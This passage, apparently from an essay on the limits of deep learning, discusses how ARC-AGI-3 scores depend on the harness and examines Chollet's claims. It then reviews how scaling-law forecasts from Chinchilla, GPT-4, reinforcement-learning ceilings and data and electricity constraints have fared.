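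Some of the gains may come from practice with this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and it has not explained the improvement. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzles, and found that its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move. On another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, although his test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model. If he is right, the model's training space had grown, much as Lake and Baroni enlarged their network's training space by letting it practise with changing words.

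### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Under it, Astra keeps only the notes it has written and loses its hidden reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it becomes too long. OpenAI built these functions for general use, not for the games.

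Astra's best scores came at different settings for how much it should reason, so a fair comparison has to use the same setting for both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

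Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also more than three times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again.

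OpenAI had complained about the test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and condensed records, compared with an official score of 7.8 per cent. The title claims only a tripling, so the two figures are probably not directly comparable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

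This distinction seems right. In tests with Duke University before the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The person who wrote that harness had solved part of the problem. Letting a model remember its own reasoning gives it no outside information about the game, and the people in the human tests could remember theirs. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but it is a poor measure of the most a model can do.

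Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, claims 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 with its own harness. The project is advertising its software, and the foundation did not verify the figure. The newest score is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) was the first model to reach 100 per cent. This would be a large advance with the Standard harness, but would show little new if the model used OpenAI's adapter.

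ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but that prediction also failed. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder described at the launch, but Astra used about half as many actions on average.

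People are still ahead by other measures of efficiency. The semi-private set has at most 110 games, since 25 of the 135 are public, so the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost at least $170 per game. A human tester received about $18 for attempting and completing one. Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts all the experience a system has had, but the score doesn't count what Astra learned before its first move.

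### Did deep learning pass the test?

Chollet argues that something beyond deep learning solved the puzzles. In his view, deep learning fits a curve to data and then freezes it, while the successful systems search or learn during the test. His best evidence is that scaling up base models 50,000-fold raised their ARC-AGI-1 scores by only about ten points, and adding reasoning at test time then raised scores by more than sixty. Someone who relied on his 2017 argument would have correctly predicted the small gain from scaling, at a time when many people expected larger models to be enough.

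But the additions were themselves largely deep learning. Test-time training uses gradient descent, and so does the training that reinforces good chains of thought. Vakde's transformer uses no language model, hand-written search or program library. These systems easily qualify as deep learning by LeCun's definition, and a defender of the language claim can call them new programs in the same language.

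This is partly the dispute Marcus and Bengio had over what counts as deep learning. Chollet's definition at least leads to the prediction that a frozen network which answers at once will fail on puzzles with new rules. The prediction held for base models until 2025. Astra's score of 96.7 per cent without reasoning does not clearly refute it, because a game takes many moves and the adapter preserves the earlier ones.

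Another of Chollet's claims has held up less well. The textbook states that deep learning has "basically no ability to generate program-centric abstraction", by which he means exact, reusable rules rather than rough similarities. Yet Astra's notes on the games include plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, in a shorthand it made up as it played. With the Standard harness, these notes were its only memory. ARC Prize describes them as compact symbolic models of the game. The network produced them as text, without a separate module for symbols, presumably helped by the code and mathematics in its training data.

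His statement that ARC-AGI-2 would require more than the known kinds of test-time adaptation is harder to judge. Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent about sixteen months after the benchmark appeared. Anthropic may have used an unpublished method, but from what outsiders know about such models, the score seems to have come from more and better training of the same kind.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and does not claim Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do.

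Chollet's research company, Ndea, is still pursuing the plan he sketched in 2017. According to The Decoder, its system would build a library of abstractions and combine them into a new program for each task. The models that solved his puzzles resemble that plan in some respects, since they write programs, run them and correct them. But most of their abstractions are still learned by gradient descent and stored in a network's weights.

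## Forecasting limits from scaling curves

Chollet's best evidence against base models was how little their ARC-AGI-1 scores rose as developers scaled them up. Researchers can estimate a limit from a trend like this without a theorem about what networks can compute or learn. They train networks of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and look for the point where the curve flattens or the next improvement becomes unaffordable. The curves for language models are unusually smooth, and companies use them to plan training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

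### A formula for the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/7 gives a loss of about 1.95. If the loss averages 1.95 over a large body of text, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

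Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the added loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the added loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

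DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters. The formula implied that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better with the same computing power, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training one, called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
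| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted curves that led to different advice. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in all its runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. This skewed the curves, and developers had meanwhile built models that were too large for their data.

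### Why the floor is not a ceiling on ability

The loss in this formula never falls below *E*, however large *N* and *D* become, but *E* is not necessarily the point where language models stop improving.

But Hoffmann and colleagues interpret *E* as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. Even such a predictor could not know for certain what name a novelist will give the next character. *E* is therefore a property of the text, not the network, and *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) calls it the irreducible loss "inherent to the dataset". The floor differs between kinds of text. Chinchilla's loss is 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.71 on a collection of books, presumably in large part because code is more predictable.

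A model that reached the floor could need more skill than most of the people who wrote its training data had. When a text gives the product of two long numbers, an ideal predictor assigns the correct digits a probability close to 1, so it must be able to do the multiplication. The same applies to the last line of a proof that took its author a year.

Because the loss is an average, a skill can also go from nearly absent to reliable without visibly changing the curve. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model's probability for these answers rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss then falls by only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

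Even the value of *E* is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the formula, getting 1.82 for *E* instead of 1.69. Hoffmann's group confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The old and new fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97. But that loss is 0.25 above the floor in the old fit and only 0.16 above it in the new one, which leaves about a third less room for improvement.

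### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a large body of internal code that was not in the training data.

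OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. It based the predictions on smaller models that had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI fitted the logarithm of each model's success rate, which shows progress from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100, although a model with either rate would usually fail a single test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

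The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore leaves out the problems that small models never solve, which matter most to someone looking for a limit.

Some skills did not follow their earlier trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

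*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. It is marked right if each of three wrong answers gets 10 per cent, but wrong if one of them gets 40 per cent. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers, as well as the probability of the right one.

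### Equally good fits, different futures

GPT-4's loss was predictable partly because OpenAI trained the smaller models with the same methods. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a similar test on Delphi, a public set of 88 training runs that share one recipe. The seven largest runs used up to 333 times as much computing power as the largest run used to fit the forecasts. The Delphi team's own forecast missed the losses of these seven runs by 0.018 on average. An ordinary fit of the Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149, more than twice the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the same data can produce both good and bad forecasts.

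A good fit to past runs does not show which kind of forecast one has. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the set, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. A target that would cost $10 million to reach according to one curve can cost more than $1 billion according to another that fits equally well.

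Limits are hard to forecast from scaling curves because a curve that falls steeply towards a high floor can pass through nearly the same points as one that falls gently towards a low floor, and the two may separate only later. More careful fitting reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that differed 75-fold even though both were within 1 per cent of the best possible fit.

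The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and its prediction for a 12-billion-parameter model was 0.5 nats too low. In *Skaling* (2026), a rival to the Chinchilla formula had only about a third of its error on larger models, although the two fitted one set of runs almost equally well, explaining 99.8 and 99.5 per cent of the variation respectively. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that standard confidence intervals are too narrow for predictions beyond the data.

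These forecasts assume that the training recipe stays the same. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), changing the data or the optimisation can change the curve itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, therefore describes a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

### The price of 5 per cent error

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is the most explicit attempt to infer a limit on deep learning from scaling curves. It uses data from 1,058 papers on image classification, translation and other tasks to compare how much computing power each system used with how often it erred. The figures here are from the original version, not the 2022 revision.

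"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" plots the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, against computing power. Both scales are logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line. If performance is 1 divided by the error rate, computing power rose with about the ninth power of performance when measured by the number of operations in one pass through the network. When computing power was estimated from the hardware and training time, the exponent was about 14. The paper's theoretical argument gives a minimum exponent of 4.

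The best error rate at the time was 11.5 per cent. Getting it down to 5 per cent means improving performance 2.3-fold, and the cost of doing so depends enormously on the exponent:

| Exponent | Increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 28-fold |
| 7 (low end of the 95% interval around 9) | 340-fold |
| 9 | 1,800-fold |
| 14 | 116,000-fold |

Thompson and colleagues projected an increase of about 100,000-fold, which matches the last row. At the prices of the time, training would cost about $100 billion instead of $1 million. They also fitted an exponential curve, which described the data roughly equally well. It gave a cost of $10¹⁹, or about 100,000 times the yearly output of the world economy.

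They did not expect anyone to pay this. They concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets "along current trends", and that researchers would have to make it far more efficient or turn to other methods. This is a limit on the cost of one way of making progress, which is narrower than the title suggests.

Nobody spent $100 billion on ImageNet, but in 2022 Google's CoCa reached an error of 9 per cent on it after training on about 2,000 chips for five days. An exponent of 14 implies that reaching this error would take roughly 30 times the computing power of the 2020 systems. NoisyStudent, one of those systems, had used about 1,000 chips for six days. Allowing for the age of its chips, the actual increase was probably closer to fourfold.

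The 5 per cent target may itself be a poor one. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that about 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. A classifier that named every object correctly would therefore have an error of about 6 per cent, and could reduce it only by learning the labellers' mistakes. Like *E*, this floor is a property of the data. In 2025 and 2026 the leading laboratories were competing on programming, mathematics and interactive puzzles, so the ImageNet forecast is of little use in predicting where their progress will stop.

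### How fast the curves move

Thompson and colleagues allowed for better algorithms in a check on their results. They estimated that three years of algorithmic improvement had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, improvement equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase would take 15 years.

More recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models not tested on the same benchmarks. In December 2025 Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, estimated algorithmic progress at the frontier at about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. At ninefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain would take a little over five years. At the ends of the range, it would take about three years or more than ten. Image classifiers may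 not improve at the same rate as language models, but a projection that holds the algorithms fixed can evidently go out of date very quickly.

Much of the algorithmic progress so far came from a change of architecture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of about 350. Following Hoffmann's advice about model size and data instead of Kaplan's contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6.

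At small scale, the same collection of improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, so their curves differ in slope as well as starting point. Someone who extended the LSTM's curve would have badly underestimated what later networks could do, and would have seen little sign of the error in a small experiment with both architectures.

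### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

A method that reaches the same result with less compute shifts the scaling curve sideways. Whether a new method can also raise the level at which the curve flattens is a separate question, and it puts the question of deep learning's limits in measurable form. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the stage of training that rewards a language model for correct answers.

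They described the share of problems a model solves by a curve with an explicit ceiling:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/compute)^*b*)

The midpoint is the amount of computing power needed for half the possible gain, and *b* determines how steep the rise is. Two invented recipes show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 20 per cent and have *b* = 2. The fast recipe has a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and a ceiling of 50 per cent. The slow one has a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 60 per cent.

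| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 59% |

A team that stopped after 2,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which methods that looked better at first fell behind later.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the predicted curve. A larger model also followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

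They then varied the recipe:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Calculating the last layer with 32-bit precision | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Chains of thought of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
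| Generating answers continuously while training goes on | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
| Another way of normalising the rewards | Little difference |

The effect of numerical precision is the most instructive. One program generated the model's answers and another updated its weights, and small rounding differences led them to compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. This rounding error was much of the reason the original run levelled off at about 52 per cent, but someone watching the run might have concluded that the model had reached the limit of what reinforcement learning could teach it.

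Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most of the resulting recipes ended close to the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even going back to lower precision made little difference to the smaller model. The ceiling evidently depends on how the parts work together, so it would be too simple to credit each change with its own share. Repeated runs of the same recipe also varied by about two percentage points, which makes small differences hard to attribute to any one change.

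The ceiling of a stable recipe was predictable, but it applied only to that recipe, with that model, on that kind of problem. Critics of deep learning can fairly say that a flattening curve is evidence of a real obstacle. Defenders of the language claim can answer that the obstacle may disappear when someone rewrites the program, as it sometimes did here. They could not have predicted from the fitted curve which rewrite would work.

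### The record of the forecasters

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the researchers estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent, which they called impractical. In June 2022 Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent with 540 billion parameters. The estimate might still have been right for 2021 models that were simply made larger, but Google had trained Minerva on a great deal of mathematical text, let it write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers.

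Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH benchmark, organised a contest in the summer of 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. They predicted that the score on MATH would be 12.7 per cent in June 2022 and would not reach about 50 per cent until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57 per cent where Chinchilla reached 67.5. They overestimated progress on another benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

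Experts seem to have kept underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, found in 2026 that its median expert was probably doing so.

Two other forecasts, both by men who knew the technology well, were much too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In the same year Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the drive did not take place on time.

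These errors are compatible. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, while these two forecasts were about whole jobs. A benchmark is a fixed target that many teams can work towards, whereas a radiologist also talks to patients and colleagues, deals with unusual cases and takes responsibility for mistakes. A forecaster can be right to expect both rapid progress on a test and slow change in the corresponding job, but someone who assumes the job will change as quickly as the test scores will tend to predict that change too early.

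### Text and electricity

Progress can also slow because the inputs run out. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods implies that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, using about 30,000 times as much computing power as Gopher. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human-written text was roughly 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets kept growing at the same rate.

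Developers can repeat the text or have a model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for such training to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then tested it on models up to 20 times larger, trained on the same text up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8 per cent of the loss. At a given loss, models trained on repeated text did about as well on other tasks as models trained on paraphrases. The result is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how far repetition and paraphrasing can extend the remaining text. Reinforcement learning needs less text, because a model can learn from its own attempts wherever a program can check the answers.

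If developers always divide computing power optimally between model size and data, the Chinchilla formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.15th power of computing power. Halving that part therefore takes about 90 times as much computing power, or about 50 times with Besiroglu's constants. Suppose a company trains a model over three months on chips that draw 100 megawatts. To halve that part of the loss in the same time, with the same chips and algorithms, it would need between 5 and 9 gigawatts, about the output of five to nine large nuclear reactors.

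Better algorithms would reduce this demand. If they improved ninefold a year, which is Epoch's central estimate, they would offset a factor of 90 in about two years. At the low end of Epoch's range, this would take about four years. Grid connections and power stations often take longer than that to build. A forecast that electricity will stop progress by a given date therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is among the least certain numbers in the calculation.
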